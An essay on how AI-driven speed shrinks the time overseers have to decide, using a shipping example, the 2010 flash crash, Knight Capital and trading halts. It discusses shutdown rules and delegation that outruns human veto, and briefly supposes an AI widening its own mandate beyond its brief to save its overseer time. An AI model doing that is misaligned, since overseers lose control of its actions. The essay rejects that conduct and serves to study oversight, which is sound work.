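# How AI-driven events shorten the time people have to decide

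## How events can outrun a person whose AI obeys

AI systems now trade securities, search software for flaws, help armies choose targets and do a growing share of scientific research. They do much of this faster than the people responsible for them can read a summary of it. Even people whose AI follows every instruction can run short of time to decide what to tell it, because markets, enemies and competitors keep moving while they think. Much AI safety work concerns a different danger, that an AI system might stop following instructions.

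Suppose two coffee importers, one in Hamburg and one in Rotterdam, each use an AI to book space on container ships. Both AIs need a director's approval before they spend money. A storm closes the Brazilian port through which both firms ship. Within minutes, each AI finds that one ship leaving from another port still has room, prepares the booking and asks for approval. The Rotterdam director approves it after ten minutes. The Hamburg director first spends an hour consulting the bank and two large customers, and by then the ship is full. Her AI did nothing wrong and would have followed either decision, but booking the ship was no longer possible by the time she was ready to decide.

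The *overseer* is the person or institution whose instructions an AI follows, here each director. An *intent-corrigible AI* is one that tries to do what its overseer wants and accepts correction and shutdown. The term describes the AI's aims, so such an AI may still be bad at its job, and its overseer may still want foolish things. The *decision window* is the time between noticing that a choice is needed and the last moment when choosing still makes a difference. *Deliberation time* is the time people need to understand the choice, consult each other and settle it. The *binding deadline* is whatever fixes the end of the window, such as a missile's flight time or a rival's next move. In Hamburg it was other firms' bookings. The director lost ground because she had to think and compete in the same hour. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has proposed separating these two activities.

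### The arithmetic of the decision window

Let *D* be the moment of the binding deadline, *N* the moment when somebody notices that a choice is needed, and *E* the time it takes to carry the choice out. The decision window *W* is then

*W* = *D* − *N* − *E*

If people need a deliberation time *T*, trouble begins when *W* is smaller than *T*, and the shortfall is *T* − *W*.

The numbers below are invented. The storm closes the port at 9:00. In the first row, the other importers book by telephone. In the second, they have AIs like Rotterdam's. In the third, Hamburg has also bought a better AI.

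| | Ship is full | AI raises the alarm | Booking takes | Window | Deliberation time | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals book by telephone | 10:30 | 9:05 | 10 min | 75 min | 60 min | +15 min |
| Rivals use AI | 9:40 | 9:05 | 10 min | 25 min | 60 min | −35 min |
| Hamburg upgrades too | 9:40 | 9:01 | 1 min | 38 min | 45 min | −7 min |

In the third row, Hamburg has improved everything it controls and is still seven minutes short. It sees the storm sooner and books faster, and the AI's briefing has cut fifteen minutes from the discussion. The alarm and the booking originally took fifteen minutes together, so Hamburg can't save more than that on them unless it learns of the storm before it arrives. The rivals' AIs have cut the time available by fifty minutes. Most of the time Hamburg still needs is spent waiting for the bank and the customers to answer the telephone, which it can't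 speed up.

Real deadlines are usually more gradual than this. The price of the last containers rises before they run out, so each minute of delay costs money, but no single minute decides the outcome. The director also doesn't know that the ship will fill at 9:40. If she believes it could fill at any moment, she may sign at 9:10 and give up half an hour she could have used to decide. A rival's reputation for speed can therefore shorten deliberation even on a day when the rival is slow.

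### How AI shortens the window, and how it lengthens it

The table shows the most obvious way AI can reduce the time a person has to decide, which is by making the deadline come sooner. AI can also fill the time before the deadline with other decisions. Suppose that on the same morning the Hamburg AI also asks the director about a late supplier, a currency contract and a damaged container, and each question takes her twenty minutes. If she deals with those first, the shipping question waits an hour, and even the 75-minute window in the first row leaves her fifteen minutes for a decision that needs sixty. Governments would face the same problem in the thought experiment, discussed later, in which a century of technology arrives within ten years. The AI can put the urgent questions first, but then the AI has chosen the order, and the deadline for a question at the bottom may pass before anyone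 has looked at it.

Rivals can also disrupt a deliberation already under way. Say that twenty minutes into the Hamburg director's calls, her rival in Rotterdam takes half the remaining space. She had been deciding whether to ship forty containers, but now there is room for only twenty, and she has to decide which of her two customers goes short. Some of what she had settled no longer applies, so she has to call people back. Rotterdam's move has made her decision take longer while leaving her less time to make it.

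AI can also give people more time to decide. Its most valuable help is early warning, the only kind that can add time before the event itself. A forecast at 7:00 that the port will close at 9:00 gives the director two more hours, provided that nobody else has it. If Rotterdam buys the same forecast, the ship may be full at 7:40, and Hamburg will have gained nothing. A competitor who knows sooner acts sooner, whereas a storm's timing doesn't depend on who knows about it. Early warning should therefore help most where nature or physics sets the deadline, and less where a rival does.

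Faster analysis reduces the time people need to decide rather than extending the time they have, but the effect is the same for the person deciding. An AI that has already read the loan agreement can tell the director what the bank will probably allow. She then has to either trust that answer or take time to check it. It is harder to see how analysis would speed up the part of deliberation in which several people have to agree.

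Faster execution gives an overseer more time to decide, because someone who can act in one minute can decide nine minutes later than someone who needs ten. Faster execution also filled the ship by 9:40. Much the same is true of the other aids, since a capability that gives one overseer more time tends to leave another with less. Whether people end up with more time or less depends on who has the capability and whether their deadline comes from a rival at all, so it can't be calculated in advance.

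### The argument in steps

The worry can be set out as an argument.

1. An intent-corrigible AI leaves the veto with its overseer. It waits for approval where the overseer has asked it to, and it stops on command. (True by definition.)
2. In some situations, waiting costs the overseer something that no later decision can recover. (Empirical.)
3. That cost grows as rivals and their AIs get faster. (Empirical.)
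4. Sometimes the cost of further delay exceeds what the overseer can expect to gain from further thought. (Empirical, since it depends on the size of both.)
5. So an overseer whose AI obeys perfectly may rationally decide before deliberation is complete, or delegate the decision to the AI.

Another set of invented figures illustrates step 4. The director thinks that ten more minutes of calls have a one in ten chance of uncovering a mistake that would cost €30,000, so the calls are worth about €3,000 to her. If the price of space rises by €1,000 in those ten minutes, she should keep calling. If faster rivals push the rise to €5,000, she should sign. Her AI is the same in both cases. If the possible mistake would cost €3 million instead, the calls are worth €300,000, and she should keep making them even if the ship sails without her. The conclusion uses "may" because the risk of a serious mistake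 is a reason to wait, and speed alone doesn't cancel that reason. The choice is hard when a mistake and a delay could both be ruinous.

Delegation can leave a person too little time to object, even though it appears to keep everything that step 1 promises. The director might give her AI standing permission to book up to forty containers below a certain price. She can withdraw the permission whenever she likes, but that choice has its own decision window. If the AI books in one minute, she has at most a minute to notice and object. After that, she can only forbid further bookings and must accept the one already made.

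The director could have decided in advance what to do if a port closed, cleared the plan with the bank, and given it to the AI. Planning like this probably covers a large share of ordinary business, but it only works for events that somebody thought of. That share shrinks as AI brings about more new kinds of event, and if the AI promptly carries out a plan made for a different event, the result can be worse than having no plan.

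Another reply is that an AI that really tries to do what its overseer wants would understand that she wants time to think, and would look for ways to get it. It might find that the shipping line sells refundable reservations and suggest one at 9:05, which would turn a 25-minute window into a day. A good assistant does this, and the argument above rather neglects it. But it only works when the other party is willing to allow a delay, as a shipping line might be, and an opponent in a war won't agree to one. The Hamburg AI also has no authority over the one in Rotterdam, however well it understands its own director.

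Both directors might prefer that everyone wait an hour before booking, but each would gain by booking early while the other waited. Waiting alone would put either of them at a disadvantage, and making both AIs more obedient would not remove that disadvantage. A *slowing mechanism*, a rule or device that delays events for everyone, could help by giving people longer to decide. For example, the shipping line could announce at 9:00 that it will take no bookings until 10:15.

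The strength of the argument depends on steps 2 to 4, and the facts behind those steps differ from one setting to another. For example, a stock exchange can stop trading for five minutes, but nobody can pause a missile in flight.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers aim at something like step 1, though it is an idealisation. On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models it builds itself. According to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), the draft would require those models never to resist correction or shutdown, and to treat any breach of the code as a failure, a rule aimed at AIs that go to dangerous lengths to finish a task. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that the company's overriding aim is for humans to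 keep meaningful control. Microsoft was not yet training models on the draft when it appeared. It planned to revise the draft after a public consultation and use the new version from 2027.

The rules also cover AIs that work for other AIs. According to *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026), any system to which a model delegates work must keep to limits at least as strict as the model's own and must honour shutdown instructions. The model also may not expand its own goals beyond what its operator requested.

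A coffee importer with such a model could halt it and all its helpers with one order. That is useful, but it is all a shutdown rule can provide. The director could still give the order at 10:10, but the ship has room only at 9:10, and the rule doesn't help the director decide by then. The ban on enlarging goals may even slow the director down a little, since the model has to ask before going beyond its brief, and each request adds to the questions already waiting. The ban is still worth keeping, because an AI that widened its own mandate to save its overseer time would lose what makes it safe to use.

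Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a similar policy. A spokesperson said the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). The spokesperson was responding to a report that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems and think that in many cases it should.

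Mills collects remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that contain two different reasons for handing decisions over to AI. In February Amodei said that society will want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. People who share this view point to self-driving cars, and argue that people should drive less once the evidence shows that the cars are safer than human drivers. This reason applies even without a rival or time pressure, as long as the AI decides better. In the same month Amodei said that fully autonomous weapons may eventually be necessary to defend democracy if adversaries deploy them first. This second reason depends on what adversaries do. It could hold even if the weapon judged worse than an officer with an hour to think, provided the officer would not have that long. Amodei's remark, at least in the short form that Mills gives, doesn't mention speed, but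 speed is presumably a large part of why such weapons are hard to counter with slower ones. If so, the chief executive of a company that trains its AI to defer has accepted something close to steps 3 and 5 for the case of war.

Amodei rejected the report's wider suggestion the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him calling it "absurd" to say that he favours surrendering free will to AI, and writing that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for the sake of efficiency or security. Mills also reports him saying that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they decide worse. Someone who holds this view values people making the decision themselves, apart from how well they make it. In the terms of step 4, an overseer would then need a stronger reason to sign early or delegate. But the adversary's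 weapons would arrive just as soon, so anyone who keeps the decision in human hands for this reason still has to make it before then.

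## The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

Financial exchanges keep records detailed enough to measure how much it cost to wait, and how quickly that cost rose, on at least one afternoon. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and then regained most of the loss, in what is now called the flash crash. Automated programs did much of the trading. They were far simpler than today's AI, and most seem to have done exactly what their owners wanted.

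The standard account is a joint report, dated 30 September 2010, by the staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It centres on the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Traders buy and sell it electronically on an exchange run by CME Group in Chicago. An investor who owns a lot of shares can sell E-minis as insurance, because if the market falls, the investor gains on the contracts, which helps offset the loss on the shares.

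### From 2:32 to 3:00 in the afternoon

*Crash Cart*, a statement by CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010), describes markets already nervous about economic news from Europe, and sellers who had trouble finding buyers by mid-afternoon.

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as insurance for its shareholdings. The company set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. The program sold the contracts in about twenty minutes. When the company had made a sale of this size within the previous year, it had used human traders alongside programs that took account of price and time as well as volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

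The early buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. They had soon bought about 3,300 more contracts than they had sold, and at 2:41 they began selling off the excess. The price dropped 3% in four minutes. With few other buyers, the fast traders then sold mostly to one another. In the fourteen seconds after 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the market's volume, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The regulators' staff compared this to a game of hot potato. By then the standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level.

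The last drop was too quick for anyone to see. CME's chairman, Terrence Duffy, told the US Senate two weeks later that the price had fallen 12.75 points in about half a second as several participants sold a total of 1,100 contracts (Duffy, 2010). For most of that hour, the gap between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell had been a quarter of a point, the smallest possible. It widened to 6.5 points for less than a millisecond, too briefly to warn a trader who relied on it as a sign of trouble.

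At 2:45:28 an automatic exchange rule called Stop Logic paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause. It sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, at more than twice the earlier pace, while the price was rising. Heavy selling alone therefore can't explain the fall, because the market could absorb the program's sales once there were buyers again.

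A separate crisis in individual shares got worse as the E-mini recovered. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had set their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could check whether the data were right and how much risk the firm was carrying. Stopping was sensible for each firm because it gave staff time to think, but it left the market short of buyers and sellers when it needed them. Some orders could then be filled only at placeholder prices that no one had expected to be used. Some shares changed hands for a cent or less, and others for as much as $100,000.

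Most share prices were back near their earlier levels by 3:00. After the close, the exchanges agreed to cancel over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities because their prices were more than 60% away from those at 2:40.

### Why the program sold faster as the market fell

A program that sells a fixed share of trading volume can speed up its own selling. Suppose, as an invented example, that other investors trade a steady 10,000 contracts a minute. The program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume, including trades that its own selling set off. In a calm market, each contract it sells goes to a buyer who keeps it, which adds one trade. In a hot-potato market, fast traders pass each contract along, so it changes hands ten times within the minute.

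| Minute | Calm: program sells | Calm: total volume | Hot potato: program sells | Hot potato: total volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 10,900 | 900 | 19,000 |
| 2 | 981 | 10,981 | 1,710 | 27,100 |
| 3 | 988 | 10,988 | 2,439 | 34,390 |
| 4 | 989 | 10,989 | 3,095 | 40,951 |
| 5 | 989 | 10,989 | 3,686 | 46,856 |

The feedback dies out almost at once in the calm market, but in the other market the program is selling four times as fast after five minutes, even though no new investor has arrived and nobody has changed their mind about what the shares are worth. If *V* is one minute's volume and each contract changes hands *m* times, the next minute's volume is 10,000 + 0.09 × *m* × *V*. Volume levels off as long as *m* is below about 11 (1 divided by 0.09). With *m* at ten, it levels off only when the program is selling 9,000 contracts a minute. With *m* above 11, the selling accelerates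 until the program has nothing left to sell.

The fund's rule relied on the assumption that high volume meant plenty of buyers, which is reasonable on most days. On 6 May, much of the volume came from traders who wanted to sell what they had just bought, and the program could not distinguish their trades from those of buyers who meant to hold.

### Disputes about the cause

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used the CFTC's records of every E-mini transaction on 6 May and the three days before, including the account behind each one, to sort accounts by how they traded. When prices fell, the high-frequency traders kept buying and selling in large amounts while holding little, as they had all week. In early versions of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders had not set off the crash but had made the price swings worse.

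This finding can be read as a defence of the fast traders, since their programs neither malfunctioned nor stopped trading. But it also shows that the price could collapse even when everyone's software worked as intended. The fund wanted to sell over twenty times as many contracts as the fast traders held when they began selling, and these firms had never committed to holding more.

CME Group disputed the weight that the regulators' staff put on the fund's order. In a letter to the SEC, it maintained that its markets had functioned properly, and counted 5.7 million E-mini contracts traded that day. The fund's 75,000 were about 1.3% of that. But CME had an interest in defending its own market, and the hot-potato trading inflated total volume, since a contract that ten traders pass along counts ten times. A better comparison is with investors who meant to keep what they bought, and by that measure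 the fund's order was very large. According to the joint report, longer-term sellers sold a net total of over 80,000 contracts between 2:32 and the pause, while longer-term buyers took only about 50,000.

In April 2015 the US government charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel in order to mislead others about supply and demand. On the afternoon of the crash, Sarao's program had kept large sell orders in the E-mini market, moving them constantly so that nobody could accept them. At times they made up a fifth or more of all visible offers to sell. Prosecutors argued that this had helped to create the imbalance behind the crash, and Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. His plea did not establish how much the spoofing contributed to the crash, and he had switched the program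 off by about 2:41, before the steepest part of the fall. The economist Eric Aldrich, the law professor Joseph Grundfest and the astrophysicist Gregory Laughlin examined the order data in 2017 and thought it highly unlikely that his orders could have caused the crash. The fake orders may well have reduced liquidity when traders were already nervous, but it is hard to argue that they did more than that. Chilton's conclusion that there was "no one culprit" has held up, although he reached it in 2010, before anyone outside the investigation had heard of Sarao.

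### How long anyone had

The fund oversaw its selling program and could have stopped it at any moment. Based on the price, it had little reason to do so before 2:41, and the low came at 2:45:28, so it had about four and a half minutes to notice, decide and act. That might be enough time for one trader with the authority to stop the program, but not for a meeting. Stopping would also have left the fund without the insurance it wanted just as the market was falling.

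Only the exchange's pause gave people more time to decide, and five seconds is too short for anyone to deliberate. The pause helped other programs rather than people. Duffy said it was meant to give willing buyers and sellers time to come in. After the regulators published their report, CME Group (2010) urged them to require similar pauses in all share markets. US exchanges had by then begun to adopt circuit breakers for individual stocks. The timing of the recovery suggests that the pause worked, but this is a single case, and bargain hunters might have bought at that price anyway.

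### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Two years later, a single firm caused a smaller disaster. Knight Capital was a broker responsible for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains how a routine software update cost the firm more than $460 million.

Knight's order-sending system ran on eight servers. A technician copied new code to only seven of them, and nobody checked. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders carried a signal that switched it on. That function had once counted the shares already traded so that it would stop when a customer's order was complete. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function. When the market opened at 9:30, the server began to fill customers' orders and, with no working counter, kept trading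 after they were complete.

Over about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders became 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it would have to buy back. It lost an average of roughly $10 million for every minute that the fault ran. The loss nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

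Knight's staff could have had far longer to decide. From 8:01 an internal system sent 97 e-mails that identified the fault, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and people generally didn't read them. Someone who had opened one would have had almost an hour and a half before the market opened, when a delay would have done no harm. In the formula for the decision window, *N*, the moment when somebody notices, came about ninety minutes later than it could have.

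After 9:30 senior staff saw an enormous position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. But their monitoring screen didn't show the limits, lagged when trading was heavy and couldn't block orders. The technology team looked for the cause while the system stayed connected to the market. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which then began to malfunction like the eighth.

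The software would not have resisted being disconnected. Disconnecting it would have lost Knight some business and embarrassed the firm, but each further minute of diagnosis lost it $10 million. By the reasoning of step 4, the team should therefore have disconnected it first and investigated afterwards, though this is easier to see in hindsight. The SEC faulted Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Such guidance would have let the staff make most of the decision in advance. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but had not fitted one to this system.

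### What carries over to AI

A capable AI would probably have avoided both mistakes. An AI broker that could identify why the fund was selling would have taken the price into account. One that could identify what Knight's customers wanted would have detected that their orders were already complete, and would presumably have read the 97 e-mails too. If crashes happened only because programs were too simple to identify their owners' goals, better AI would make them rarer.

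The economists Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada worry about AI that makes no mistakes. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024), they use a game-theoretic model, which describes mathematically how each firm's best move depends on what the others do. They find that AI amplifies weaknesses the financial system already has, such as heavy borrowing and a shortage of ready cash. AI does this partly through speed and better information processing, and partly because firms draw on common data. Strategic complementarity also contributes, meaning that each firm gains more from an action when more of the others take it. A crisis that used to unfold over days or weeks could be over in minutes or hours.

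A bank run shows how this works. Suppose a bank owes money to 100 lenders and can repay only 30 of them immediately, though it could repay everyone within a year. Each lender is happy to wait if the others wait, but once a lender expects 30 others to withdraw, its best move is to be among the first. The central bank has to arrange an emergency loan before the thirtieth withdrawal. It has up to a week if lenders take a week to read the accounts and guess at each other's intentions, but at most ten minutes if their AIs do this in ten minutes. Each AI that shortens the time available is serving its own overseer well.

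A similar event has happened without AI traders. Depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender, on 9 March 2023 and had asked for about $100 billion more by the next morning, when regulators closed it. Phones and online banking were enough for the run to happen in less than two days.

The behaviour of high-frequency traders is poor evidence about the danger of a run. They decide how to trade over the next second and try to hold almost nothing overnight. A run depends on larger decisions, such as whether to keep lending to a bank, which firms have mostly left to people and committees. Because people and committees decide slowly, the authorities have had time to respond, though nobody planned the delay for that purpose.

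Danielsson and Uthemann also expect AI to calm small shocks, because a system that recognises an unjustified fall in price will buy, which halts the fall. If both predictions are right, markets with more AI would be calmer on most days but their rare crises would be worse, so a few quiet years would be weak evidence that they were safe.

So far this is mostly a forecast. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England told a central bankers' conference on 30 June 2026 that trading firms were still using autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk work such as research (Breeden (2026), *Agents of change*). She added that this could change quickly, and that AI agents responding alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility when markets are under stress. She thought that keeping a human in the loop for everything such agents do was unlikely to be realistic. In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee,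 which watches for threats to the whole financial system, gave a similar warning about volatility and liquidity, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The damage in 2010 came from a loss of buyers, and one of the committee's members, Jonathan Hall, has warned that trading agents might threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, or collude (reported in Jakubowski (2026), *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

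Experiments with AI traders haven't yet settled the matter. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) put language models into a laboratory market that tends to produce bubbles and crashes when people trade in it. The experimenters controlled the asset's true value, and the models' orders alone set its price. Some markets used copies of a single model, and others mixed different models. The models mostly kept the price close to the true value, with much smaller bubbles than people produce, which fits the hopeful half of Danielsson and Uthemann's argument. Their strategies also varied less than people's do. That similarity is harmless while their shared judgement is right, but the Bank of England worries about what happens if they all decide to sell. The models are now old, and the experiment included no lenders who could withdraw their money and no firm that could fail. In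 June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, launched a larger simulation, *Project Logos* (2026), with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. It uses language models as portfolio managers, and Breeden has said that the central banks hope to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

The flash crash did little lasting harm, which limits what we can conclude about AI from it. The companies behind the shares were worth about as much at 3:00 as at 2:30, so buyers had good reason to return. The exchanges could also cancel the most extreme trades that evening, which gave people time to decide after the event. The threshold for cancelling was 60%, so an investor whose standing instruction had sold shares at 40% below the 2:40 price kept the loss. Knight got little relief, since the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks.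 Writers on autonomous weapons often cite the crash as a warning, though an army can't reverse a strike as the exchanges reversed these trades.

A bank run is harder to reverse than a fall in share prices, but easier to reverse than a missile launch. The authorities can lend to the bank or guarantee its deposits, but a bank that has sold its assets cheaply and closed can't reopen within minutes. The safeguards that helped in 2010 also belonged to central exchanges. Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund expects AI to carry fast automated trading into markets where assets change hands less often and by private agreement. In *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, Adrian (2026) warns that circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well there. No single exchange can pause all trading for five seconds in a market made up of thousands of private deals.

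## Trading halts and built-in delays

Stock exchanges have used halts and delays to slow trading for almost forty years, and because they record every order, economists can measure the effects. Some delays last for minutes, which gives people time to think. Others last a tenth of a second or less, which only removes the advantage of being slightly faster than other traders.

### Stopping the whole market

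On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 22.6%. Trading became so disorderly that some of it stopped on its own, and a presidential task force concluded that it would be better to plan such stoppages in advance. US exchanges introduced the first planned halts, called circuit breakers, in 1988.

The current version depends on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close. A fall of 7% stops trading in all US shares and share options for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it for another 15. Neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards. A fall of 20% closes the market for the rest of the day, whatever the time.

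Exchanges arrived at these numbers by trial and error, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The breaker first stopped trading on 27 October 1997, when the thresholds were falls of 350 and 550 points in the Dow. Share prices had risen so much that 350 points was only a 4.5% fall, which the market had already reached on 11 days since 1945. Trading stopped at 2:36 p.m. and resumed at 3:06. Within 24 minutes the Dow had dropped another 200 points and hit the second threshold, which closed the market for the day. The consensus afterwards was that the thresholds were too low. They were also close together, and the prospect of an early close may have added to the selling. In 1998 the exchanges moved the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30%. In the flash crash of 2010 the Dow fell about 9% and recovered without a market-wide halt, so the exchanges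 lowered the thresholds to their present levels.

In 1988 the first halt lasted an hour. The exchanges cut it to thirty minutes in 1996 because computers could sort out a backlog of orders faster, and today it lasts fifteen. Shortening the halt makes sense if its purpose is to match buyers with sellers, but is harder to justify if its purpose is to give people time to think, since people don't think any faster than they did in 1988.

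The current rules had their first real test in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, when the index fell past the 7% threshold on four days.

| Date | Crossed 7% at | Lowest point | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −9.8% | −5.2% |

Before each halt, the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators, and kept it open until every stock was trading again. The share exchanges' computers automatically stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities. CME, where the E-mini futures trade, had no automatic link, so its staff listened for the announcement on the call and then stopped trading by hand. This took about a minute, during which about 4,400 contracts were traded.

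The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had worked. Prices swung less from second to second once trading resumed, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the halt's end. But the group consisted of exchanges, advised by large trading firms, so the people who ran the rule were also judging it. They also couldn't observe the same four days without a halt. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used a statistical comparison designed to isolate the halts' effect. It found that prices moved more just after reopening and that the gap between offers to buy and offers to sell widened. But trading volume rose, and buyers came back, particularly for the stocks that had fallen hardest. Their return probably matters more than a few minutes of rougher trading, because a lack of buyers was what made the flash crash so severe.

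Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, doubts that the halts were needed. In Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, he says there were "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index neared the threshold. Investors had learned that a pandemic would shut down much of the economy, and lower prices were a reasonable response. On this view, regulators should look for direct evidence of a malfunction before they halt trading, because a large fall in prices doesn't prove there is one.

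Fifteen minutes is also far too short for a government to decide how to respond to a pandemic. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates almost to zero on Sunday 15 March, when the share markets were shut. Nights and weekends stop trading for much longer than any circuit breaker, though nobody introduced them for that purpose. The weekend didn't guarantee a good result, since the index was down 7% one second after Monday's opening. But these breaks are getting shorter. According to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), US exchanges planned to start overnight trading in December 2026, as part of a move to trading 23 hours a day, five days a week.

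### Pausing one stock at a time

The market-wide rule is based on how far prices have fallen since the previous day's close, while a second US rule, called limit up-limit down, is based on how fast a single stock is moving. Exchanges compute the stock's average price over the previous five minutes and forbid trades more than a set percentage above or below it. The limit is 5% for most large companies and 10% for most smaller ones. With a 5% limit, a stock that has averaged $25 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25.

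If the lowest offer to sell drops to $23.75, a 15-second countdown begins, during which trading can continue at that price. If buyers take the offers there or the sellers cancel them before time runs out, the countdown ends and trading continues normally. Otherwise trading in the stock stops for five minutes. The limits follow the average, so a stock that falls slowly enough can lose a third of its value over a day without a pause.

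The LULD Plan Operating Committee counted 97,195 countdowns in 2025, and 10,763 of them, about one in nine, became pauses. In the other cases, orders changed within the fifteen seconds, and programs presumably made most of those changes. The two stages reserve the five-minute pause for cases that programs don't settle by themselves.

The rule performed badly on Monday 24 August 2015, after a sell-off in Asia. The SEC counted 1,278 pauses in individual securities that day, 1,058 of them in just 327 exchange-traded products (InvestmentNews, *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*). Most such products are funds that hold many shares and trade like a single share. Traders need the prices of the shares inside a fund to tell what it is worth, but the New York Stock Exchange opened many shares late because its staff handled part of the process by hand on volatile days. By 9:35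 it had opened trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 companies. Traders who would normally have bought underpriced funds couldn't be sure which ones were underpriced. Late openings can't be the whole explanation, because a large fund of Nasdaq shares also swung wildly, and those shares had opened on time.

The same gap in information kept the market-wide breaker from halting trading. The breaker needed a 7% fall in the official index, which used Friday's closing price for every stock that hadn't yet opened. According to the SEC staff's findings, summarised in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the index was down 5.2% when the largest fund that tracks it was down 7.8%.

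Each exchange had its own procedure for restarting a stock after a pause, and the Investment Company Institute (ICI), the funds' trade association, argued that these differences may have added to the turmoil. A five-minute pause can help a trader who uses it to learn what a share is worth, but that morning the pauses made decisions harder for other traders by taking away prices they needed. Exchanges later changed how they set a stock's first reference price when it doesn't trade in the opening auction. Hughes found in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan* that pauses then became more than 75% less frequent, so many of the earlier ones had probably served no purpose.

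### The magnet effect

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent year for its shares. A move of 5% in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% would close the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5% and trading stopped. Seven minutes after trading resumed, the loss reached 7%. On 7 January this second fall took one minute, according to DW, and the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening. That evening the regulator suspended the rule, which Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016) called the shortest-lived in the history of China's markets.

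A spokesman for China's regulator denied that the circuit breaker was the main cause of the slump, but conceded that it had done more harm than good (Fortune, *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout*, 2016). Analysts told Fortune that the thresholds were too low and too close together. Americans had concluded much the same about their own breaker in 1997.

Traders and economists call the likely mechanism the magnet effect. It works like this:

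1. An investor owns shares that she is happy to keep, as long as she can sell them later if the news gets worse.
2. The market falls close to the threshold. If trading stops, she will be stuck with the shares, whatever happens in the meantime.
3. She therefore sells some now, although she thinks the price is fair.
4. Other investors reason in the same way, and their selling pushes the price closer to the threshold.
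5. A halt now looks more likely, so the next investor has a stronger reason to sell. Eventually the selling causes the halt that everyone was trying to avoid.

A halt that should give investors more time to decide can leave them with less, because anyone who might need to sell has to do so before it starts, and the start gets closer as the price falls. China's design made this worse. After the first halt, investors knew that a further drop of two percentage points would stop them from selling until the next day, and many evidently used the fifteen-minute pause to decide to sell as soon as trading resumed.

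The rush resembles the bank run described earlier. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) notes that circuit breakers are the standard tool against such runs in securities markets but are poorly understood. A halt may stop a run if it surprises people, but if they see it coming, they have another reason to join the run. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) had earlier shown in theory that traders who expect a halt would bring their trades forward, and that prices could swing more as a result.

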